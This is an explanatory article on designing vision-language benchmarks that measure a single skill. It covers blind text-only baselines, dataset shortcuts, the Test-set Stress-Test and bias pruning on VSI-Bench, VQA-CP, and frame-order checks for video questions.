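# Designing AI benchmarks that measure one skill: controlling for language cues, time, viewpoint and distractors

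## What a benchmark score can and cannot mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of questions a model answers correctly, and people treat it as a measure of an ability, such as counting objects or working out the layout of a room from several photographs. That interpretation is often unreliable, because a model can answer correctly without the ability or answer wrongly despite having it. Designers who want a score to reflect one skill therefore vary the scenes and questions in controlled ways and measure how the score changes.

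Most of the examples come from visual question answering, in which a vision-language model (VLM) receives images or video with a question about them, such as "How many chairs are in this room?", and replies in text. Multiple-choice questions also include a few answer options. An item consists of the question, its images or video, and the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. Chance level is the score that random guessing would earn under the same scoring rule, which is 25% when every item has four options.

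### Skill, confound, shortcut

The target skill is the ability a benchmark's designers claim to measure. Anything else that raises or lowers the score is a confound. A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without the target skill.

Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with traits that cannot be observed directly, such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by checking what else the scores correlate with. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with students'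 career aims. If they do not, but do correlate with peers' ratings of how tense the students are, the anxiety explanation becomes more plausible.

Applied to AI, construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the target skill. It depends on the claim, so a benchmark can have high validity for one purpose and none for another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". For example, scores on a set of room photographs may support the claim that a model recognises furniture but give no support to the claim that it combines several views into one layout.

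Confounds can push a score up or down. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) calls these effects construct-irrelevant easiness and construct-irrelevant difficulty. Easiness arises when stray clues let someone answer correctly for the wrong reason. In visual benchmarks, the clue is often the wording. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models the question text without the images and put the text-only solvability of MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, at 51.2%. A single frame can also give away the answer to a video question that supposedly requires the whole clip, as can the order of the options in a multiple-choice test. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% on a multiple-choice test with a fixed layout by always choosing the third option.

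Difficulty unrelated to the skill being tested can lower a score. An object may be too small to make out at the resolution the model receives. *VisRes Bench* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved at every level of a visual reasoning test when the images grew from 512 to 2,048 pixels a side, but its scores stayed low, so resolution explained only part of the failure. A task may also require long memory. In *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model count objects across room tours lasting from ten minutes to two hours, and it scored near zero whether it received 32 frames, a single frame or written captions. We cannot tell from such a score whether the model cannot count, cannot remember or cannot recognise a chair it has already seen. A model that knows the answer can also be marked wrong because the answer format is too strict or the answer key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks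 from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) says that reported accuracy absorbs such defects "silently".

Whether something is a confound depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Messick, who calls the matter "tricky and contentious", gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of broader mathematical power. Reading small print in an image is a confound in a test of spatial reasoning but is the skill being measured in a test of document reading. On language, Yang and colleagues similarly concede that a model's knowledge of what rooms usually contain is useful in many settings and becomes a problem only when a benchmark claims to measure seeing.

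### Two models that both score 70

Two models can both score 70 on a benchmark of 100 four-option items, even if only one of them uses a shortcut. Suppose 40 of the items can be answered from the question text alone. Model A answers those 40 that way and gets 30 of the other 60 right. Model B solves 60 items by skill and guesses on the remaining 40, getting 10 of them right because one guess in four is correct.

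| | 40 items answerable from the text | 60 items without a shortcut | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 correct (100%) | 30 correct (50%) | 70 |
| Model B | 28 correct (70%) | 42 correct (70%) | 70 |

On the 60 items without a shortcut, B solves 36 by skill and guesses the other 24, getting 6 of them right by luck, so it scores 70%. A scores 50%. If A also guesses whenever it lacks the skill, 20 of its 30 correct answers come from skill and 10 from luck, so it has the skill for one-third of the items, compared with three-fifths for B. This gap is wider than the gap between their scores. The textbook correction for guessing, (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), does not fix the total score. It turns 70% into 60% for both models, which is correct for B but nearly double the share of items for which A has the skill.

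Educational testing has a compact way to write this down. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, borrow from it two probabilities: the guess probability *g*, of a right answer without the skill, whether by luck or by shortcut, and the slip probability *s*, of a wrong answer despite the skill. If a model has the skill for a share *p* of the items, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*.

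A score alone cannot determine *p*, *s* and *g*, because different combinations of them can produce the same score. For model B, *p* is 0.6, *s* is 0 and *g* is 0.25, which gives 0.70. For model A, suppose its skill covers a third of the items in both groups. Then *g* is 1 on the 40 items with a shortcut and 0.25 on the rest, an average of 0.55, and the formula again gives 0.70. A third model could have the skill for 80 items, lose 15 of them to tiny objects or a strict answer format, guess 5 of the other 20 correctly, and also score 70.

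Adding more items to a benchmark would not help if they shared the same flaw. Classical test theory treats errors as random noise that averages out over a long enough test. Jo and Wilson point out that this assumption fails for current models, whose answers shift systematically with phrasing and formatting. An error caused by an awkward question template recurs on every item built from it.

Building the table above requires the result on each item and a way to tell which 40 items have the shortcut, so published totals are not enough. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues more generally that many validity problems are invisible in aggregate scores, and supports this with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million model responses to over 160,000 items. Evaluators produce item-level results on every run but mostly discard them.

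### What a designer can change

A designer who wants to tell A from B can change the scene structure or the query type. Scene structure is what the images contain and how they present it, including the number of objects, which objects hide others, the number of viewpoints the model gets and the length of the clip. Query type is what the question asks for and in what form.

BedBench, the benchmark in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, varies both the scene and the query on one task. The model is given two pictures of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, rendered from opposite sides, and must report the number of blocks of each colour. Human volunteers got this right 93.3% of the time and the best model 7.2%. To change the scene, the researchers laid the same blocks out as flat, separate tiles and kept the task the same. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight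 model, rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. To change the query, they kept the original pictures but replaced the single request for all the counts with twelve questions about one colour each. Across twelve open-weight models, average accuracy on the colours present in the object rose only from 32.5% to 33.2%.

So the obstacle was something about the three-dimensional presentation, not the length of the requested answer. The comparison can't show which part of the presentation was responsible, because flat tiles remove hidden blocks, the need to combine two views and the spatial arrangement all at once. The flat version also exposed a confound unrelated to spatial reasoning, which was telling gold from yellow. Counting them as one colour raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 52.4% to 89.8% on the tiles, but only from 3.0% to 6.0% in three dimensions.

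Questions can also break a task into parts. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) pairs simple questions about a block structure, such as how many columns or layers it has, with harder ones, such as how many objects are visible in a second view but not in the first. If a model answers the simple questions correctly but fails the harder one, its problem is more specific than an inability to see the blocks.

Tight control can make a benchmark too narrow. Messick warned of tests so narrow that they leave out important parts of what they are meant to measure, which is one reason some designers prefer natural photographs and video.

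### How often designers make the case

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the field handles all this. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. To qualify, a paper had to introduce a new benchmark, or substantially modify an old one, and report how language models performed on it.

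The reviewers coded each paper against a fixed list of questions on the phenomenon (their word for the target skill), the task, the scoring metric and the claims. They coded 46 of the papers twice. Agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The screening excluded benchmarks that need audio or video, so the results describe text and still images.

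Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many competing definitions or no clear one. (The tally in the review's appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, would put the contested share slightly above half.) On either count, more than half of the benchmarks rest on a contested definition or on none. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) interprets the review the same way.

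Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity, but the standard for evidence was low. A designer could meet it by arguing that the tasks resembled real programming work, or by suggesting that the design better captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar skills, which can provide evidence of what psychologists call convergent and discriminant validity. To compare results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

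Of the review's eight recommendations, the most directly relevant to confounds is to measure the phenomenon and "only the phenomenon". Bean and colleagues suggest testing a task's incidental demands separately. If a benchmark needs world knowledge it isn't meant to measure, they would test that knowledge first and adjust the scores. If it requires a strict output format, as 21.1% of the reviewed benchmarks did, they would test formatting alone and allow retries. They apply the same advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning, where an arithmetic slip can spoil a well-reasoned answer. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, but Bean and colleagues would prefer to let the model answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates.

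Nearly all of these remedies guard against scores that are too low. Shortcuts make scores too high, and they are harder to catch because they produce correct answers, so there are no errors to examine.

### Blocking a shortcut and showing a skill

A natural way to check a score is to think of a shortcut, block it and see whether the score falls. Yang and colleagues did this for a range of video benchmarks, running a model on the question alone, on a single frame and on captions. They found that the model could largely answer many of the benchmarks from the captions. They then built VSI-Super to make shortcuts harder to use. In its recall task, annotators edit an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a room tour and splice the tour into a video of up to four hours. The model must list, in order, the four places where the object appeared.

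No model can answer that question from a single frame, but Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) showed within weeks, in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, that four frames are enough. Their program, NoSense, uses an off-the-shelf model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. NoSense compares each frame with the name of the object, keeps the four best matches and picks the option whose order of places fits them best. It has no language model and no representation of space. It scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones, while the benchmark designers' own system scored 45.0% on the ten-minute videos.

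The designers accepted the experiments but disputed the conclusion. They replied that a search function can find a sentence hidden in a long document, but the task can still test whether a language model can find the sentence by reading. They had also assumed that a model would not have access to the question while it watched, though they conceded that their paper had not made this clear. NoSense violates that condition. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the score depend on a rule about how models take the test, and the score alone does not show whether a model followed the rule.

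Another way to check a benchmark is to work out how a model with the skill would behave, then test for that behaviour. VSI-Super also has a counting task, in which the model counts the distinct objects across a series of rooms. Udandarao and colleagues repeated each ten-minute video several times in one stream. The number of distinct objects stays the same, so a model that recognises rooms it has already visited should give the same answer. The score of the designers' own method fell from 42.0% to 0% after five repeats, because it counted every revisited room as new. This is strong evidence that the method lacks the skill, whereas a stable count would have been weaker evidence that it had the skill, since a model that always answers "twelve" would also give a stable count.

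*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this asymmetry as a theorem. In its task, a model watches a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and reports the droplet's speed, which requires the distance in pixels *m*, the scale *c* on the ruler and the frame rate *f* given in the prompt. If the ruler is relabeled so that every mark stands for twice the length, a model that measures the speed must double its answer. If the answer does not change, the model ignored the ruler, but it may have tracked the droplet carefully or may have given a stock number without using any of the inputs. If the answer doubles, the model used the ruler, but it may still have ignored the frame rate.

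Suppose the reported speed has the form *k* · *m*^*x* · *c*^*y* · *f*^*z*, where an exponent of zero means the model ignores that input. Each change to the inputs gives one linear equation in the three exponents, so it takes three independent changes to determine them all. Doubling the ruler's scale a second time adds no new equation. This method works only if the model's answers follow the assumed form. One model that Khanbayov and colleagues tested did not follow it, since its responses to two different relabellings implied exponents of opposite sign. They also calculated how often a model could report the ruler's scale correctly without reading the ruler. With three ruler settings in equal shares, the best such strategy is right a third of the time, so a score of 30% would not be evidence that the model reads the ruler.

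## Questions that can be answered without the images

A blind test is the easiest check on a visual benchmark. The evaluator removes the images or video, keeps the question and answer options the same, and runs the model again. In the example of the two models that both score 70, a designer would use this test to look for the 40 items that can be answered from the text alone. A blind score well above chance means that such items exist.

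A single blind run also counts lucky guesses as passes, so it helps to repeat it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 tasks in intuitive visual reasoning, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times without the images. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Tossing a coin to answer yes-or-no questions would give seven questions right at least once for every one right all three times. Here the ratio was almost 17 to 1, so luck explains most of the passes. One task asked whether a musician could reach out and touch the director without standing up. The blind model correctly answered no and explained that the director was too far away, but without the image this explanation could only be a guess.

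### Early blind baselines

Blind tests are about as old as visual question answering. Early models learned the task from a dataset's own training questions, so researchers made a blind baseline by training a second model on the questions and answers alone, which let it learn patterns in the dataset. Today, evaluators usually take a model that is already trained and withhold the images.

For *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers for questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that needed the image. Their question-only model still scored 50.4%, against 57.8% for a version that also received the image. People scored 40.8% without the image and 83.3% with it. Common sense can't explain why the question-only model beat people who couldn't see the image, so it had presumably learned regularities of the dataset, where "yes" made up 59% of the yes-or-no answers and "2" made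 up 26% of the number answers. On "how many" questions, one question-only model scored 43.8%, and adding the image lowered that to 40.3%. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) reports a similar pattern on DAQUAR, an earlier dataset about indoor scenes, where its model scored 17.2% from the questions alone and 19.4% with images, while people who could not see the images scored 7.9%.

The same problem also appeared in language-only tests. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0%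 of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, it labeled about 53% correctly.

The clues came from how workers wrote sentences to fit a requested label. They often produced a contradiction by adding "not" or "nobody", and a sentence that was neither implied nor contradicted by adding a purpose ("to help provide for her family"). The word "cat" signalled a contradiction, probably because many of the source photographs showed dogs. The instructions may also have introduced some of the clues. Their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs of implication.

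The best full model Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the test items their classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) proposed that, at a minimum, the answer should depend on both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers also give away their labels.

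### VQA-CP: changing the answers between training and test

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, tried to make these habits lower a model's score. They pooled the questions in VQA and grouped them by their first few words and their correct answer, so that all the "What color is the ..." questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. A model may learn in training that things are usually white, and then face a test where "white" is never the answer to that type of question. They called the new split VQA-CP, for "changing priors", where a prior is the answer a model would give without seeing the image. About 99% of the content words in the test questions also appear in training, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure.

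On the version built from VQA v2, a question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. Models that received the image also became less accurate. The strongest of them dropped from 59.7% to 36.3% overall and from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. Two of the other models swapped places in the ranking.

VQA-CP was a good demonstration, but it did not last as a benchmark. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that, for a given type of question, the answer frequencies in the test set were roughly the inverse of those in training. Most published methods for VQA-CP exploited this, deliberately or not, and many researchers had also tuned their models on the test set because the dataset had no validation set. The paper built a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training.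 On some question types, simple tricks of this sort beat the best published methods, so a high score on VQA-CP does not necessarily mean that a model used the image.

### Knowledge and statistics

VQA-CP also requires the designer to control the training data. Most current benchmarks consist only of a test set, and the models being tested have already been trained on a large share of the internet. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two ways a model can answer correctly without the images. A knowledge-based shortcut uses what the model learned in pretraining, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, to answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the benchmark itself, such as one answer being correct far too often.

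Their main example of the statistical kind is VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*. It has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes. Four of its eight tasks concern layout: counting objects, judging which object is nearest, giving the direction of one object from another, and planning a route. Three involve measurements (the size of an object, the size of a room, the distance between two objects), and the last involves the order in which objects appear. People wrote the route questions, and a program produced the rest by using annotated 3D scans to fill templates such as "How many cabinet(s) are in this room?"

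Templates make it cheap to write thousands of questions, but the answers inherit whatever pattern the rooms have. In VSI-Bench's counting task, "2" is the correct answer 53% of the time, according to *ReVSI* (2026), a later reconstruction of the benchmark. Always answering "2" scores even higher than that, 62.1%, because of how the benchmark marks numbers. For a prediction *ŷ* and a true value *y*, the score is

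mean relative accuracy = the share of *θ* in {0.50, 0.55, ..., 0.95} for which |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y* < 1 − *θ*.

The score is the share of ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that the answer meets. If the true count is 3, an answer of "2" is off by a third, so it meets four of the ten tolerances and earns 0.4, but the same answer earns nothing if the true count is 4.

CV-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of counting, position, depth and distance in still images, has similar regularities. Brown and colleagues found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them, while a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that mentioned one. The way designers construct questions can also leave cues in the wording. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model can identify unanswerable questions. In one subset, a classifier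 given only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, because the designers had made the unanswerable ones by deleting options or using stock phrases.

Knowledge plays a larger part in benchmarks that resemble school exams. *MMGist* reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one model family and found that blind scores rose with the size of the language model on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. Bigger language models know more, so this result is consistent with blind models relying on knowledge for MMMU and on statistical patterns for VSI-Bench.

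The two sources overlap. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm on their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A model could learn this from kitchen catalogues or from the test answers.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

An ordinary blind test finds what a model can already answer from the text. It does not find what a model could learn to answer if it picked up the benchmark's habits, which is what the question-only baselines of 2015 measured. Brown and colleagues bring that older form of the test back for benchmarks that have no training set. Their procedure, the Test-set Stress-Test, goes as follows:

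1. Split the test items at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Take a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the questions, options and correct answers of four folds.
3. Score it on the fifth. A multiple-choice item earns the probability the model gives to the correct option, and a numerical item earns its mean relative accuracy.
4. Repeat until every fold has been the held-out one, then average over all items.
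5. Subtract the model's zero-shot score, which is its score on the same items with no such training.

Each item gets its score from a model that never trained on it, so memorising answers doesn't help, but learning patterns that carry over from one item to another does. The subtraction removes what the model could already answer before training. For VSI-Bench, the procedure takes about 36 minutes on one high-end chip.

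| | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding. VideoMME is a general video benchmark.)

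The comparison between VSI-Bench and MMStar is the best argument for the extra work. MMStar's 1,500 items come from six older benchmarks and were chosen to need their images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes discarding candidates that language models could answer blind, then reviewing each remaining one by hand. Qwen2-7B's zero-shot score is 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice items, both close to the 25% chance level, so both would pass an ordinary blind test. After training on the other folds, the model gains 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench items.

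MMMU shows the opposite combination. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training Qwen2-7B on four-fifths of the test set doesn't improve its accuracy on the remaining fifth. That training should have helped if GPT-4o's success came from patterns that the questions share. GPT-4o's correct answers more likely come from knowledge of the subject matter or earlier exposure to the questions. The MMStar paper found that benchmark items had leaked into the training data of both language models and VLMs, and the stress-test can't distinguish memorized answers from worked-out ones.

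The −0.7 depends on averaging probabilities. Counting an item as right when the model's top choice is correct gives +5.4 instead, about the same as on MMStar. CV-Bench's gain also varies between roughly 13 and 18 points across runs. The large difference between VSI-Bench and MMMU remains despite these variations, but small differences between benchmarks do not mean much. A low gain is also only a lower bound, since a better probe might learn more.

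Random folds can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test sets, so the probe may learn about that room rather than rooms in general. Keeping all the questions about a room in one fold lowers the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0.

A model can learn a benchmark's answer patterns without training on the test answers, because training questions made from the same templates share those patterns. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about rooms outside the test set, then fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Anyone who saw only the first result would conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

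### Pruning and its control

The stress-test also scores each item, and a designer can use these scores to decide which items to delete. Brown and colleagues' procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, deletes a batch of the items that the probe answers best, retrains the probe on the rest, and rescores them. It repeats these steps until it reaches a set number of deletions or no remaining item scores above a threshold.

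The retraining is needed because deleting examples can create new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues describe a case from SNLI, where the word "no" is a strong sign of contradiction. If a designer deletes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word then appears almost only in the other two classes and becomes a sign that the answer is not contradiction.

Deleting any items changes the scores, so targeted pruning needs a control that deletes the same number of items at random. The measure for comparing them is the vision-blind gap, a model's score with the video minus its score without it. If targeted pruning widens the gap more than random deletion does, the extra widening comes from which items were deleted.

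Brown and colleagues made the pruned benchmark they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters for each question type rather than with this algorithm. The filters use statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The table gives the results for LLaVA-Video-7B before and after fine-tuning on the 10,000 template questions.

| | VSI-Bench: video / blind / gap | VSI-Bench-Debiased: video / blind / gap |
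|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 / 25.9 / 10.8 | 31.3 / 20.3 / 11.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 / 44.7 / 12.4 | 48.7 / 32.0 / 16.7 |

Deleting the same share of items at random left the fine-tuned model's gap at 12.4 on average, so the widening to 16.7 depends on which items were removed. Part of the widening is arithmetic, because an item that a model gets right without the images can't add to the gap, so removing such items tends to raise it. The result is evidence that the filters found the right items, but it doesn't show whether the model is any better at interpreting images. The automated algorithm was less effective than the hand-written filters, producing gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 for the same number of deletions when it ran within each question type.

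As a control, Brown and colleagues deleted the 100 items with the highest learned gain from MMMU, which had few learnable shortcuts to remove. The tested model's gap went from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that 1,000 random deletions produced. This is the hoped-for result, but the control is weak because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

The filters removed 2,768 of the benchmark's 5,130 items (54%), but not evenly across question types. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2.3% of the easy ones. The average score on the remaining items therefore reflects a different mixture of skills, which is why Brown and colleagues present the pruned set as a separate benchmark and not as a replacement. They did not rerun the stress-test on the pruned set. The fine-tuned model's blind score of 32.0 is also still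 well above the 20.3 it had before fine-tuning.

The list of items to delete also depends on the probe. Besides the language model, Brown and colleagues used a random forest, a simpler statistical method that works from hand-made features such as an object's average size. The two methods' lists of 200 VSI-Bench items to delete had only about 19 items in common.

A small drop in score on the pruned set does not by itself show robust spatial ability. When moving from VSI-Bench to VSI-Bench-Debiased, LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points before it had learned any of the template habits and 8.4 points afterwards. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models lost only 6.3 points, and takes this as a sign of robust spatial ability. That loss falls between the two LLaVA-Video-7B results, and only blind scores for the *Ouroboros-Spatial* models could settle what it means.

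### Other remedies

Rewriting the questions targets the patterns directly while keeping the tasks. ReVSI rewrote the questions in VSI-Bench and rebalanced the answers. It added counting questions with the answer "1" and questions that require adding the counts of two kinds of object. It also dropped objects whose size hardly varies, such as beds, and asked for the farthest object as well as the nearest. The annotations were redone by hand across 381 scenes.

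The improvement was uneven. The score from always giving a task's most common answer fell from 62.1 to 52.2 on counting and from 47.9 to 31.9 on relative direction, but rose from 32.0 to 40.1 on absolute distance. The absolute distance score probably rose because the designers had removed distances under one metre. The scoring rule tolerates errors in proportion to the true value, so a single mid-range guess scores better when there are no very short distances. Averaged over all tasks, the score fell only from 34.0 to 31.4.

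The ranking of models changed much more. Cambrian-S-7B, a model trained for spatial tasks, scored 67.5 on VSI-Bench and 49.1 on ReVSI, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 60 on both. ReVSI also corrected wrong answers and left out questions about objects missing from the frames a model received, so the shortcuts don't explain all of the change.

Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing a skewed dataset to deleting its easy items, because the fault lies in the proportions rather than in any single item. Deletion also removes legitimate content, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. VQA v2 balances each question separately by pairing it with two similar images that have different answers.

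Removing the answer options takes away some clues but doesn't reliably prevent models from answering without the images. In the original VQA, the question-only model scored 55.9% when it could choose from 18 options and 50.4% when it had to produce the answer itself. But on VSI-Bench, the stress-test gain was larger for free numerical answers (+21.9) than for multiple choice (+13.6), because a typical value is easy to learn and earns partial credit. If a designer keeps the options, it helps to include better wrong ones, such as those VQA collected from people who had answered the question without seeing the image.

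Designers can also accept the bias. Brown and colleagues leave that decision to them, and it is reasonable when the knowledge that helps a model answer without the images is part of the skill being tested, as it may be on an expert exam. Publishing the blind score beside the full score takes little work and lets readers judge the bias. For a benchmark that claims to measure seeing, rewriting the questions looks like the best choice if the designer has the resources for annotation, because pruning on the scale of VSI-Bench-Debiased changes what the average score measures.

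### What a blind score at chance level leaves untested

A benchmark can have a chance-level score without images simply because its designers removed every item that a particular model could answer without them. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, filtered a set of video questions this way. They asked a model each question three times without the video, shuffled the options each time, and removed the items it always got right. Its text-only accuracy on the remaining test items was 19.3%, below chance. After they fine-tuned the same model on training items filtered the same way, its text-only accuracy rose to 49.8%, so the filtered items still contained patterns the model could learn to exploit without the video.

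Even with these patterns, the model's accuracy with the video rose from 49.1% to 89.6% on its own test. But on Perception Test, a video benchmark with different wording, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1% while text-only accuracy rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. The model relied more on the text and was no better at the task.

Blind scores also depend on whether a model is willing to guess. Brown and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals as wrong answers, which is fair but makes a cautious model look free of shortcuts. ReVSI showed Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, an entirely black video and asked how many objects of some kind it contained. The model correctly answered zero 99.8% of the time. ReVSI then removed only the frames that showed the object, leaving the rest of the room visible. The correct answer was still zero, but the model gave it just 34.7% of the time. It may have guessed from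 the type of room or mistaken something else for the object, and the black video had not exposed the problem in either case. On the same cut videos, Cambrian-S-7B was right 1.1% of the time and people were right every time.

Item-level blind results need a baseline because models can score the same with and without the image by coincidence. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found that a pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 303 of MMStar's 1,500 questions, or 20.2%. When the blind answers were matched to the wrong questions, 17.0% of the items still tied. The excess is about three percentage points, a much less serious failure than 20.2% would suggest for a benchmark whose designers chose every item to need its image.

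Some shortcuts can't be detected by removing part of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral. Neither word reveals the label alone, so a model that sees only one sentence stays at chance, while a model that sees both can score 100% from the code words without understanding either sentence.

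They found a milder case in the real dataset. Adding only the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole premise. For example, given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", it correctly answered "contradiction", because people who face a camera in the training examples tend to be smiling. The equivalent in a visual benchmark would be an item that a model solves by combining the question with one trivial feature of the image.

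The image alone can also give away the answer. In one of the benchmarks that *From Knowing to Abstaining* examined, the designers had made questions unanswerable by masking part of the picture, and a classifier that saw only the pictures identified every unanswerable question. Designers can check for this by removing the question and keeping the image and the options, as one setting in the Polish benchmark *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) does.

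With video or several photographs, a model may also answer from a single frame. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a benchmark of spatial facts and how models use them, reports performance exactly at chance on a text-only check. The benchmark also has versions with only the first or last frame, shuffled frames or the wrong view, but its audit reports no model scores for them. The text-only result rules out one simple shortcut based on the wording, but it doesn't show whether a model needs more than one frame or view.

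## Video questions that can be answered without following time

Some questions about a video can be answered without knowing the order of its frames. One frame is enough to tell what sport people are playing. Listing the rooms in a house tour takes several frames, but they can be in any order. Order does matter for telling whether a door opened before or after the light went out. A benchmark presented as a test of temporal reasoning, meaning reasoning about how a scene changes, should consist mostly of questions that a model can't answer from a single frame or from shuffled frames.

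### Four inputs and two gains

To check this, evaluators give a model the same questions with no video, with one frame, with shuffled frames and with the full video. One frame adds what things look like. Shuffled frames add whatever that frame missed, and the full video restores the order of events. Two differences summarise the results:

multi-frame gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with one frame

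order gain = accuracy with the full video − accuracy with the same frames shuffled

*Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) tests all four inputs on MVBench, a widely used video benchmark, and on TVBench, which the paper introduces as an alternative. The table gives the accuracy of Tarsier-34B, the strongest model tested on TVBench.

| | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 27.3 | 33.3 |
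| No video | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| One random frame | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled frames | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Full video | 67.6 | 55.5 |
| Multi-frame gain | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Order gain | 6.4 | 17.5 |

Going from one frame to the full video raises scores by 22.5 points on MVBench and 20.5 on TVBench, but 16 of the MVBench points come from having more frames in any order, compared with only 3 of the TVBench points. A designer who compared only one frame with the full video would therefore think that the two benchmarks test time equally well.

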